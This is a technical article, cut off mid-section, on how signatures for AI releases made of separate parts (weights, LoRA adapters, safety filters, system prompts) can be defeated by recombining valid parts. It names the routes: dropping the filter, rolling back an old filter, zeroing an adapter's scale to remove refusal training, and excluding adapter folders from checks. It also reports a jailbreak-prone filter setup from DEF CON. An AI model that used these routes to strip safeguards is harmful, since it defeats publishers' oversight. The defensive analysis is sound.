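# Signed configurations for composite AI releases and the recombination of valid components

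## What a composite AI release contains and what a signature on it proves

A composite AI release is a set of separately made files and settings that a publisher has approved to run together as one AI system. A chatbot, for example, normally consists of a very large file of trained weights, often a smaller file that modifies them, a file used to convert text into numbers, written instructions, and one or more programs that screen what goes in and comes out. Each part is called a component. Components may come from different teams or companies, and they change on different schedules.

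Digital signatures let a recipient check that a component came from its publisher and that nobody altered it on the way. When a publisher signs each file separately, every file in a system can pass this check even if nobody approved or tested the assembled set. Combining authentic components into such a set is recombination. Engineers who secure software updates call it a mix-and-match attack, a term from The Update Framework, a design for distributing signed updates.

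### The components and what each one changes

Base weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces. They encode the system's language ability and most of its behavioural tendencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates trained artifacts such as weights from symbolic ones such as prompts and scripts. People can work out what a script will do by reading it, but in practice they learn what weights do by running them, so it matters whether anyone has run a particular combination of components.

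An adapter is a small file of weight changes. The loader, the software that reads the components and assembles the running system, applies it to the base. The usual format is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix in the base, W0, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W0 frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8. The running system then uses

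W = W0 + (α/r)BA

Multiplying the two thin matrices gives a full-sized matrix of changes. This matrix is multiplied by alpha (a constant that the trainer picks), divided by the rank, and added to the original weights. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the thin pair has 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of open models, has a library for adapters called PEFT. An example adapter in the *PEFT documentation* consists of a configuration file and a 6.3 MB weights file, for a base model with some 350 million weights.

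An adapter's effect depends on its scale as well as its matrices. According to its documentation, MindNLP, another library that supports LoRA, sets the scale to alpha divided by r by default, and to alpha divided by the square root of r when the user turns on a "rank-stabilized" option. At a rank (r) of 64, the second scale is eight times the first, so changing one true-or-false entry in the configuration can make the same weights file act eight times as strongly.

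The formula also runs on the wrong base. Nothing in the product BA ties it to the W0 it was trained with, so the addition succeeds without error on any base whose matrices have the right shape. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an adapter needs the exact base checkpoint it was trained against, that a different version gives undefined behaviour, and that no dependency specification records the pairing. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the standard loading function reads the base model's name or path from the adapter's configuration file, loads that base, and puts the adapter on top. The files under that name can change over time. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists a revision field that can narrow the choice, but it is empty by default.

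A publisher can avoid the problem by merging the adapter into the base model. Hugging Face provides a function that carries out the addition once and produces a standalone model. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) tells its customers that without this step, they must load both the base and the adapter to run the customised model. Merging takes more storage and reduces flexibility, because a company with fifty adapters on one base would have to keep fifty full-sized models.

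The tokenizer splits text into pieces and assigns each piece a number. The base model learned during training what each number stands for, so if the tokenizer is mismatched, the model still receives numbers but interprets them as the wrong pieces. For this reason, registries usually version a model and its tokenizer together. Software uses the prompt template to format a conversation. The template specifies where the instructions go, how to mark the user's turn, and what format the answer should take. It also depends on the model, because its author made assumptions about that model's output that no file records.

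The system prompt is a text of standing instructions that precedes the conversation, and it can change a model's behavior even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model, reports a test in which the company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and counted the replies that gave no help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of the production prompt. Failures fell roughly elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, with the same weights and without the production filters in either case. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from none to 0.34%. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail, so the drop in failures includes mild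 lapses as well as serious ones.

A safety filter is a separate model or program that screens inputs or outputs. Fable 5.1 has a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separately trained language model. The system uses the outputs of both to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe has to fit the internals of the model it reads, so the filter presumably depends on particular base weights, much as an adapter does.

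Two further items are more like settings than files. The first is quantization. Operators often quantize weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. The quantized model keeps the original's name, but its bytes differ and its answers can too, mostly on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning. The second is the loader and serving settings, which determine how much randomness to allow in the output, which model version receives which traffic, and how the components connect.

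A 2024 case shows how much the connections between components matter. At the DEF CON hacking conference, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, behind its companion filter, WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team discovered a problem with the set-up while processing the hackers' submissions. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made the system more permissive than the team had expected and more susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards by concealing harmful intent. The weakness lay in how the organisers had joined the filter to the model, so a check on the two components' files would have found nothing wrong. *To Err is AI* concludes that developers should document safety for the system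 as a whole, because safety depends on everything that goes into the final output.

### Digest, signature and manifest

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. In the widely used SHA-256, it is 256 bits long. If any byte of the file changes, so does the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. To sign a file, a publisher applies a private key to its digest, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A manifest is a list of components with their digests. One signature over the manifest covers every file on the list, since a replacement file would not match the listed digest.

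A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key signed exactly these bytes, which is enough to expose a tampered download or an impostor's file under a familiar name. Many models reach users without a signature. The security non-profit OWASP states in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that published models come with no strong assurances about their origin. It advises developers to check signatures and file hashes, and to keep a signed inventory of components. It lists LoRA adapters as a separate supply-chain risk because serving software lets operators download an adapter and apply it to an already deployed model.

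A valid signature does not show that a file is safe. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a software library, to publish a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude more generally that a compromised pipeline can inject malicious code and still produce valid signatures, because the legitimate build system did produce the file. Tampering is harder to check for in trained weights. An outsider can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from source and compare digests, but two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so a mismatch does not show tampering.

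A signature also does not expire by itself. If a publisher signs a filter in March and replaces it in June, the March version still verifies in December, unless an expiry date or version counter lets the loader reject it. Presenting an old but validly signed item is called a rollback.

A signature on one file covers only that file. When a publisher signs an adapter, the signature does not cover the base model, filter or prompt the publisher tested it with, unless the publisher includes them in the signed bytes.

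### One set of weights, two releases

A digest of the weights alone cannot identify a release, even though the weights make up nearly all of its bytes. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in September 2026, as "two configurations" of one model "sharing identical model weights". Fable is available to the public, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic began this arrangement with the pair in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* and continued it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026).

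Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 behave very differently on cyber tasks. In a test on known flaws in Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic publishes no such results for Fable 5.1, because the filter fired consistently across all its cyber capability tests. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, so Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A full description of the Fable release would therefore have to include a second model and a rule for when to use it.

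With version 5.2, that rule has two branches. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. It also reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% less than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

If Anthropic stores the shared weights in one format, they have one digest, and a signature on them verifies for either product. Customers use both products through hosted services and have no weight files to rearrange, so the pair is not an example of an attack, but it does show that a release needs an identity beyond its weights.

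### Two releases and fifty-four assemblies

Suppose a publisher has issued two releases, each with a base, an adapter, a filter and a system prompt, and R2 is the newer:

R1 = {B1, A1, F1, P1}

R2 = {B2, A2, F2, P2}

B and A now stand for whole components, not the LoRA matrices. The publisher signs each of the eight files separately, and the loader accepts any base, adapter, filter and prompt whose signatures are valid. In effect, the loader uses a list of permitted components (an allowlist) that doesn't specify which ones go together.

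Each of the four places has two choices, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete assemblies pass. The publisher released two of them. Of the other 14, eight differ from R1 or R2 in a single component and six take two components from each. A system can't run without the base, but it will often start without an adapter, a filter or a system prompt. If those three may also be absent, each has three possible states, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 assemblies, of which 52 were never released.

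| Assembly | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Released | {B2, A2, F2, P2} | 2 |
| Complete, from both releases | {B2, A1, F2, P2} | 14 |
| Incomplete, from one release | {B2, A2, P2} | 14 |
| Incomplete, from both releases | {B2, A1, P2} | 24 |

If five releases each have their own version of the same eight components, the components can be combined into 5 to the power of 8, or 390,625, complete assemblies, of which five are approved. Real releases often share components, which lowers the number. Many unapproved assemblies would also be harmless, or so badly broken that an operator would notice at once, so the number of assemblies that separate signatures allow is not an estimate of danger.

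An attacker can swap a component for its counterpart from another release, as in {B2, A1, F2, P2}, where the old adapter sits on a base it was never trained for. An attacker can also omit a component. {B2, A2, P2} is the new system without its filter, and it will probably run smoothly. Or an attacker can add a component, for instance by loading both adapters at once, so that the system sums two sets of weight changes that nobody tested together. The 54 combinations don't include additions. If the loader permits both adapters at once, the adapter slot has four possible states and the total rises to 72.

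The last form is to revert a component to an older version. For example, {B2, A2, F1, P2} brings back the old filter, with any weaknesses the publisher had fixed in F2. The result is a swap, but a defender can also check the file's age. Going back to R1 as a whole is a rollback without recombination, and a check on the composition of the set would accept it because the publisher once approved R1.

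Recombining valid components doesn't require the publisher's key, only write access to a download mirror, a cache or a configuration file. It can also happen by accident, when an operator updates the base model but leaves the old adapter in place.

A signature on each file is not enough to show that a running system is R1 or R2 rather than one of the other 52 combinations, and there are three views on what else to check. The first is that the publisher should sign the whole release as a unit, with one manifest and a loader that performs an exact-set check, accepting only the full set in the manifest with nothing missing, added or changed. The second keeps the separate signatures, on the grounds that bases, adapters and filters come from different makers at different times, and adds signed statements about which of them may run together. The third is that someone who does not control the machine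 needs evidence of what it actually loaded, because manifests and compatibility statements describe only what should run. This view proposes remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software and data it measured when a protected environment started.

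## The case for signing the whole release as one unit

A publisher tests and approves a whole set of components, so the simplest remedy is to sign the whole set. If R1 and R2 each have one signed manifest and the loader performs an exact-set check, it accepts only those two of the 54 assemblies. Nobody has to work out whether an old adapter on a new base is dangerous, because the loader rejects the pair either way.

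The idea comes from ordinary software, where people who distribute updates faced the same problem years ago and wrote detailed rules for handling it.

### Mix-and-match attacks in software updating

The Update Framework, begun in late 2009, built on earlier research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. Its specification defines a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker gets a client (the computer that wants the update) to accept a set of metadata that the repository never held at any one moment. The metadata are signed lists that describe the available files with their digests and sizes. According to The Update Framework's *Security*, a shorter account for general readers, the client may then install outdated versions of the software that a program depends on. The same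 account defines integrity for the whole repository as well as for single files. If a trusted party provides two files, the client should see the latest version of both, and never a pair that the party didn't provide together.

The framework divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys. The targets role signs lists of files and can delegate some of this work, so an adapter team could sign its own list. The snapshot role signs a single file recording the current version number of every such list. The timestamp role signs a short statement containing the digest of the current snapshot file, and an automated process renews that statement frequently. A root role assigns the other roles' keys.

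Suppose separate teams publish the base, the adapter and the filter for R2. An attacker who controls a download mirror wants a client to install the old filter, F1, and has kept the filter team's old list, which still has a genuine signature.

- If the attacker sends the old list with the current snapshot, the client finds version 1 where the snapshot requires version 2, and rejects the list.
- If the attacker also sends the old snapshot, its digest doesn't match the one in the current timestamp statement.
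- If the attacker sends an old timestamp statement as well, the client rejects it when its version number is lower than one the client has already accepted, or when its expiry date has passed.

A client installing for the first time has no earlier version to compare with, so at the last step it depends on the expiry date alone.

For AI releases this protection has a gap. Two components can be in the same repository without anyone having approved them to run together. If the publisher still offers R1 to some customers, one current snapshot covers all eight components, and a client can download B2 and A1 with every check passing. The specification treats the files as opaque. A publisher can attach dependency information to a file, but the application decides what to do with it. The publisher can close the gap by offering each release as a single target, either one archive or one small file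 with the digests of the components.

Uptane, a standard for updating the software in vehicles, deals with combinations more directly. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, whose software comes from different suppliers. Uptane defines a mix-and-match attack as installing a bundle in which some of the updates don't work properly together, which an attacker can do even if every individual image (the software for one unit) is valid. It also describes a partial bundle attack, in which the attacker blocks selected updates in a signed bundle but lets the rest through. In the same way, blocking only the filter update on the way from R1 to R2 would leave {B2, A2, F1, P2}.

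Uptane's defence uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the suppliers' images and signed metadata about them, and people update it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated service with a database of the units in each vehicle. An update goes as follows:

1. The vehicle sends the Director a signed report of the image that each unit is running.
2. The Director compares the report with its database and chooses a set of images. The standard requires it to take dependencies and conflicts into account, but leaves the method to the manufacturer.
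3. The Director signs a list for that vehicle, in which each image carries the identifier of the unit that should install it.
4. The vehicle checks the Director's list against the metadata in the Image repository, and in the basic arrangement both repositories must have signed for every image.

An attacker who takes over the Director alone can't introduce a new image. Release counters and hardware identifiers in the Image repository's metadata also limit the use of old or unsuitable images. But the Director picks the combination of images, so the defence against bad combinations of valid, current images depends largely on that one service.

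Courtès (2022) writes that mix-and-match attacks do not apply to GNU Guix, a package manager with more than 20,000 packages, because The Update Framework assumes a system that distributes finished programs as plain files with metadata, while Guix distributes instructions for building programs from source. The underlying reason appears to be that a single repository revision fixes every package definition and the source code it uses. Guix keeps its package definitions in a repository managed by Git, a version control system. Each definition contains the digest of the source code it needs, and Git identifies every revision by a digest that covers the contents of all its files. Users update from one complete revision to another, so an attacker has no separately signed lists to mix.

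An attacker can try to present an old revision. Guix guards against this by checking that the new revision descends from the one the user already has. Courtès acknowledges that an attacker with access to the repository could still direct users to an authentic branch other than the intended one and keep them there without updates, though he expects that people would notice quickly. An AI publisher could copy the design by recording the digests of all of a release's components in one signed revision.

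### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the Open Source Security Foundation's manifest format for AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to treat weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one verifiable unit. The industry guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring one manifest to many signatures. Separate signatures could cause "integrity drift", which presumably means that files from the same model fall out of step with each other. They also leave the user with several files, signatures and checks, and the user might skip any of the checks.

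Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The publisher runs the signing tool on the directory that holds the model. The tool computes a digest of every file, using SHA-256 unless the publisher chooses another function. For speed, it can instead cut large files into pieces of a billion bytes and hash the pieces in parallel. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each would need about 140 such digests.
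2. The tool writes a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. The tool signs the list and stores the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The recipient's tool checks the signature, computes the digests again from the files on disk, and compares the new list with the signed one.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate for a verified identity and records the signing in a public log. The Coalition recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. OpenSSF recommends checking the model each time someone uses it, including as an input to another model.

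By default, a file that isn't on the list should make the check fail. *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore's guide to the tool that implements OMS, treats a model as having lost its integrity if the two lists don't match. An extra file would appear on only one of them. NVIDIA, which uses OMS to sign packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents, tells users in *Verify Signed Agent Skills* that strict verification should fail if anyone adds unsigned files after signing. IBM, which signs its Granite models with the same tool but still labels the feature experimental, tells users to make sure before verifying that they haven't added, removed or modified any files.

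Several options relax the rule. The broadest is the ignore-unsigned-files flag, which NVIDIA offers to users whose policy allows extra files. NVIDIA advises strict verification for production unless there is a documented reason for adding files.

A second option excludes particular paths. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool leaves out Git's files by default, and a publisher can name more. Excluding a folder also excludes everything inside it. Sigstore's example leaves out the README file, and the documentation describes the option as meant for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute. Finding out whether a file affects behaviour requires testing, but the tool relies on the publisher's judgement. The person verifying can also set exclusions, as IBM's instructions do on the command line. If someone excluded the folder where the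 loader looks for adapters, the check would pass regardless of which adapters were in it.

Symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, cause an error by default. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the command for models from its online catalogue allows these links. The result can then depend on a file outside the signed directory.

The Coalition also describes a partial check for model repositories that store the same weights in several file formats. Because each file has its own digest, users can check just the format they need. This saves time, but it doesn't verify that the set is complete. The Coalition's rule for full verification is stricter, and treats the signature as valid only if all components match.

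The Coalition for Secure AI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its catalogue since March 2025 has come with a signature in the OMS format.

### The security argument and its five conditions

The argument for one signed manifest needs two cryptographic assumptions, that nobody can forge the publisher's signature and that nobody can make two different files with the same digest.

Let M be a manifest that gives, for each role (base, adapter, filter and prompt), the digest of one file. It also contains the settings, a version number and an expiry date. Let X be the set of files and settings that an operator is about to run. The loader accepts X only if

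- the signature on M is valid and M is still current,
- X has exactly one file for each role in M, and nothing else,
- the digest of each file in X equals the digest in M for that role, and the settings match.

Suppose the loader accepts a set X that the publisher never released. If the publisher never signed M, somebody forged a signature, which the first assumption rules out. If the publisher did sign M, at least one file in X differs from the file the publisher listed but has the same digest, which the second assumption rules out. So the loader accepts only sets that the publisher released.

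This argument does not depend on what the components do. That matters for AI because a loader cannot easily predict how an untested combination will behave. It also means that signing the whole release gives no protection if R2 was already harmful when the publisher signed it.

Both assumptions can fail in practice. A thief with the publisher's key can sign anything, so The Update Framework lets a publisher require signatures from several keys. Courtès notes that Git still used SHA-1, an older hash function, for its digests when he wrote, and that Guix relied on Git to detect collision attacks until Git moved to a stronger one. The OMS tool offers SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, for which nobody has published a practical collision.

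The definition of acceptance also contains five conditions that are easy to get wrong, and an error in any of them lets through a system the publisher never approved.

The manifest must list every component. Suppose the publisher's safety team stores the filter on a separate server, and the manifest for R2 covers only B2, A2 and P2. The signature is genuine and every listed digest matches, but the operator can run the system with F2, with F1 or with no filter. The manifest therefore admits three systems, although the publisher approved only one of them.

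The loader must refuse extra files. Suppose an attacker copies A1 into the directory for R2 without changing the four original files. A check that covers only the listed files, as it does with the ignore-unsigned-files flag, still passes. A loader that picks up every adapter in the directory then adds the weight changes of both A1 and A2 to the same base. The attack works only if the loader searches the directory for files, since a loader that opens only the paths in the manifest would ignore A1.

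The manifest needs to fix each file's role. Some safety filters are adapters that turn a general model into one that labels text as allowed or blocked. If F2 is one of these, A2 and F2 may have the same format and load in each other's place. A manifest that contained four digests and no roles would still match after an attacker swapped the two files. The system would then answer users with the filter's weights and screen their requests with weights trained for conversation. The answers would probably look broken, but the screening might fail silently if the software treated an unreadable verdict as permission to proceed.

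OMS prevents a simple swap of files because it ties each digest to a path. But the path determines a file's role only if the loader's rule for assigning roles to paths is fixed or signed. Uptane handles the same problem by naming the unit that should install each image.

The signature should cover settings too. An adapter's effect is proportional to its scale, so an attacker who can set the scale of A2 to zero can remove its effect without changing the file or its digest. The system then behaves like {B2, F2, P2}. If A2 contained the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, the system loses the effect of that training. OMS covers the scale when the adapter's configuration file is in the signed directory, but not when an operator passes a different value to the loader at start-up. Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section of the signature for custom fields, which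 could hold such values, but support for it was still to come when they wrote in June 2025.

Finally, old manifests must expire. A full rollback to R1, with its original manifest, meets the other four conditions, so the loader needs an expiry date, a version counter or a notice of withdrawal to detect that the publisher has replaced R1.

Here OMS offers less than The Update Framework. Maruseac and colleagues list the file digests, the optional fields and the signature itself as the parts of the signature, but no expiry date or release counter. The short life of a Sigstore certificate doesn't help either. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log entry and the certificate let anyone verify the model even after the certificate has expired. This is useful for an archive or an auditor, but a loader that should run only current releases needs something more, such as a frequently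 renewed timestamp statement.

### Exact sets and allowlists

An operator may already have an allowlist, and it may contain the same eight digests as a manifest, also under one valid signature. But the loader checks each component against an allowlist separately, whereas an exact-set check compares the whole assembly with one manifest at a time.

| Loader's rule | Accepted while R1 and R2 are both current | Accepted after the publisher withdraws R1 |
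|---|---|---|
| Allowlist; adapter, filter and prompt may be absent | 54 | 8 |
| Allowlist; all four components required | 16 | 1 |
| Exact-set check | 2 | 1 |

The right-hand column applies only if the loader receives notice of the withdrawal. R1's components are then off the allowlist, so each of the three optional places can hold either the R2 component or nothing, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assemblies. Seven of them are incomplete versions of R2, and four of those seven have no filter.

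The middle row is the strongest case for the allowlist. If every place must be filled and the publisher has only one current release, with one component for each place, the allowlist accepts the same single assembly as the exact-set check. A small publisher that always replaces its whole system could rely on the allowlist. The two rules differ when several releases are current at once, which is common where one base serves many customers with different adapters, or where one set of weights serves two products, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The publisher must then keep the components of every current release on the allowlist, which doesn't record which safeguard goes with which product.

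Shared components make withdrawal harder too. Suppose the publisher finds that the old adapter works well on the new base and builds a third release from B2, A1, a new filter and a new prompt. A1 has to go back on the allowlist, so the loader will also accept {B2, A1, F2, P2}, which nobody tested. With exact sets, the publisher can approve the third release by signing one more manifest, without allowing any other new combination.

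### Two valid manifests

The main objection to this view is that publishers often sign one model's directory rather than a whole AI system. In NVIDIA's instructions, for example, the user downloads one version of one model, such as a version of Llama 3.1 70B with a fix for tool calling, then downloads its signature and runs the check on that directory. IBM's instructions likewise apply one signature to one local copy of a model.

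The Coalition similarly advises producers to sign every model artifact they make, whether they train it from scratch or derive it from another by fine-tuning or quantization. If one company publishes a base model and another publishes an adapter for it, following this advice produces two directories and two signatures.

Suppose one directory contains B2 and its tokenizer, and another contains A1 and its configuration file. Each has a complete manifest and no extra files. An operator verifies both directories, as the documentation recommends, and both pass. The loader then applies A1 to B2. No check fails, because each manifest covers only its own directory and neither covers the combination.

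If each of the eight components of R1 and R2 has its own signed directory, the loader can again assemble 54 systems in which every part verifies. The exact-set check still works within each directory, but for the system as a whole it is only an allowlist of directories. An organisation could adopt OMS everywhere, pass every check, and have no more protection against recombination than with one signature per component.

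Supporters of whole-release signing can reply that the publisher should add another manifest on top. The existing format makes this fairly easy. Coalition for Secure AI notes that a signing tool can compute a root hash, a single digest for the whole list of files, so that other documents can refer to a model by one value. A release manifest could then contain the root hash of each lower manifest:

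| Entry | Value for R2 |
|---|---|
| Base | Root hash of the manifest for B2 and its tokenizer |
| Adapter | Root hash of the manifest for A2 |
| Adapter scale | 2.0 |
| Filter | Root hash of the manifest for F2 |
| System prompt | Root hash of the manifest for P2 |
| Release number | 2 |
| Expiry date | 30 days after signing |

The loader first checks the signature, release number and expiry date of the release manifest. It then checks that each lower manifest has the right root hash, and finally checks the files against the lower manifests. It rejects any component that the release manifest doesn't cover. If an attacker supplies the directory for A1, its own signature is valid but its root hash doesn't match the adapter entry, so the loader stops.

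The four SHA-256 root hashes take up 128 bytes and bind every file in the release, even if the base is more than a hundred gigabytes. The company that made the base doesn't have to sign again when someone else releases an adapter for it. Its original signature remains evidence of where the base came from, and the company that assembled the system signs only the release manifest. Each change to a component still requires a new release manifest, along with whatever testing the publisher does before signing.

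The Update Framework already has this layered structure: its timestamp statement contains the digest of the snapshot, the snapshot identifies the lists, and the lists contain the digests of the files. Uptane's Director similarly signs one list for a vehicle, covering images that various suppliers have signed. Software update systems therefore already use this method, but the published OMS guidance doesn't describe such a manifest for a base and its adapter.

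The Coalition proposes a related mechanism called signature chaining. At the second of its three levels of maturity, a signature establishes verifiable relationships between a model and its dependencies. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model attaches a new signature that extends the record of its origins. If the signed record for A1 named B1 as its base, a loader could refuse to apply A1 to B2. But chaining tracks ancestry, and some components of a release aren't derived from one another. F2 isn't derived from B2, nor P2 from A2, so a record of origins wouldn't show that the filter was missing or out of date.

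A release manifest also helps only if the loader requires one. The lower signatures remain valid by themselves, so if the loader falls back to checking directories one by one when the release manifest is missing, an attacker can delete the manifest and recombine the directories as before. The loader must therefore start a system only when a current release manifest authorises it. It also needs a way to tell a release manifest from a component's manifest. The Update Framework does this by labelling each signed file with its type and assigning keys to each role, and a publisher could do the same.

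Some components are hard to include at any level. If the system sends each request to a filter on another company's server, the loader has no filter file to hash, and the release manifest can list only an address and perhaps a version name. The other company can change the filter without changing any digest. A system prompt that includes the date or the user's name changes with each conversation, so the publisher would have to sign the template and the rules for filling it in.

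Deciding who should sign is also difficult. A hospital might run one company's base with another company's adapter and a filter that its own staff wrote. The maker of the base has never seen the filter, and the maker of the adapter may have tested it with a different prompt. Only the hospital knows the whole set. It can sign a release manifest for its own machines, but the signature will show that the hospital approved the combination, not that any of the makers tested it.

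## The case for signing parts separately and stating which may be combined

Many organisations are in the hospital's position. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes language-model systems that teams assemble from other people's weights, adapters, datasets and software packages, which automated pipelines fetch. The maker of a popular base model can't test every adapter that others will train on it next year, or sign a release manifest for each one.

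Supporters of separate signing want each maker to sign its own component and any claims it can honestly make about it. The deployer (the organisation that runs the system) sets a policy on which combinations of components to allow. If the policy allows it, the deployer can start using a corrected filter without anyone signing a new release manifest.

### Who signs which claims

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends what it calls the claimant model. Anyone who makes a claim about a file signs it, and each deployer decides whose claims to believe. For A2, the claims might be:

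- an integrity claim, that A2 is the file with a certain digest
- a provenance claim, that its maker produced A2 by a certain process from certain inputs
- a property claim, for example that A2 reached a certain score on a benchmark.

The deployer checks that the signer is trusted under its policy, verifies the file's integrity, and then compares the claim with the policy. The policy can also include rules that don't depend on any claim, such as a ban on pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. These checks don't establish that a claim is true. If the adapter's maker exaggerated the benchmark score, the signature is still valid, and the Coalition's remedy is to trust that maker less in future.

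Producers should sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. The Coalition also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. A model hub or an outside tester can check the existing claims and add its own.

The Coalition's guidance covers each change to a model until someone builds it into a full AI system. The deployer is then responsible for making sure the system meets the required standards. The guidance doesn't describe a signature over a base, adapter, filter and prompt together, so the final assembly, where recombination happens, has no signed record unless the deployer makes one.

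### Attestations, inventories and countersignatures

The Coalition's recommended signing format builds on in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how software was produced. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement contains a list of subjects (files with their digests), a predicate (the claim about them) and a field giving the predicate's type. A signed statement is an attestation.

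To check A2, a verifier computes its digest and looks for a match among the subjects. The match doesn't depend on file names, so an attacker gains nothing by renaming A1 to A2. But the software has to reject the file when no digest matches. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-31830* describes how, before version 0.2.3, a Ruby library for checking Sigstore signatures reported success even when the digests differed.

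SLSA (2023), a project that sets security levels for software builds, explains that build provenance is one type of predicate. It records how a file was built and from what. Google (2023) proposed treating a training run as a build. Like signature chaining, the resulting record would tie A2 to B2, but probably not to F2 or P2.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Two common formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, an international standard. In a talk at SciPy (2025), members of the OpenSSF model-signing project proposed combining such inventories with signatures and provenance, so that a company could search for every model trained on a poisoned dataset. An inventory of R2 would list its four components but wouldn't forbid using them elsewhere.

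The registry that distributes a component can also sign it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes a design in which the publisher signs a package, then the registry verifies that signature, recomputes the package's digest and checks that the publisher may use the name. The registry then countersigns a statement of the checks it made. The deployer stores a fingerprint of the registry's key and rejects packages that another registry has signed. SLSA (2025) sketches a simpler record for npm, the JavaScript registry, that shows which file a publisher uploaded to which project.

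McCann works for Mashin, a company that uses the design in its own platform. McCann compared eight package systems and found none that requires all of these steps. NuGet, the package system for Microsoft's .NET, comes closest, but its countersignature is optional and the installer doesn't check it by default. McCann's design has no procedure for revoking a stolen key. Checking a package took one to two milliseconds, but the packages were only a few kilobytes. Hashing a 140-gigabyte base would take about 43 seconds at the speed McCann measured.

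If a registry countersigns both B2 and A1, a deployer knows that the registry accepted each one, but not whether anyone has run them together. McCann also found that all eight systems choose dependencies by version compatibility alone.

### The admission gate in "Attesting LLM Pipelines"

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, at the University of Glasgow, propose a gate that decides whether an artifact may enter a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. It asks for six claims about how the maker trained the artifact and six about its release:

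| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and the sampling method | Name, version and digest |
| Training scripts and configuration | File format, excluding unsafe ones |
| Software dependencies and environment | Whether the artifact includes its own code |
| Summary of training settings, such as the learning rate | Results of malware and package scans |
| Hardware and drivers | Results of basic tests |
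| Start and end times, and digests of logs and outputs | Permissions needed, such as network access |

The maker signs the training claims as in-toto attestations. The release claims go into a CycloneDX 1.6 bill of materials, bundled with scan reports and signatures. The gate then makes four kinds of check:

1. It checks the file format and enforces safe loading.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance where they exist.
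3. It scans the packages and files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from monitoring tools that watch the artifact run.

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and writes an audit record in every case. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance is always available, so an artifact with too little evidence goes into quarantine. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and a tokenizer from a public hub. The download has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the files in a safe format. If the team then loads the files in a sandbox and sees unexpected network connections, the gate can block the files.

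Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate. Their position paper proposes an evaluation with three scenarios: a compromised software package, malicious files from a hub, and models with hidden backdoors. None of these involves recombining valid components. The plan also includes measuring delays and false alarms.

The gate also checks artifacts one at a time. B2 and A1 could both have complete, truthful claims, and no step in the published procedure compares them. None of the twelve claims is specifically for naming the base an adapter needs, although the training configuration would normally identify it. A maker could put a compatibility rule beside the required permissions, where the deployer already finds what the artifact needs to run.

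### A compatibility rule for R1 and R2

Suppose the maker of A2 signs a rule that A2 may be used only on the base with B2's digest, and only with filter F2 or later. The deployer's loader enforces the rule.

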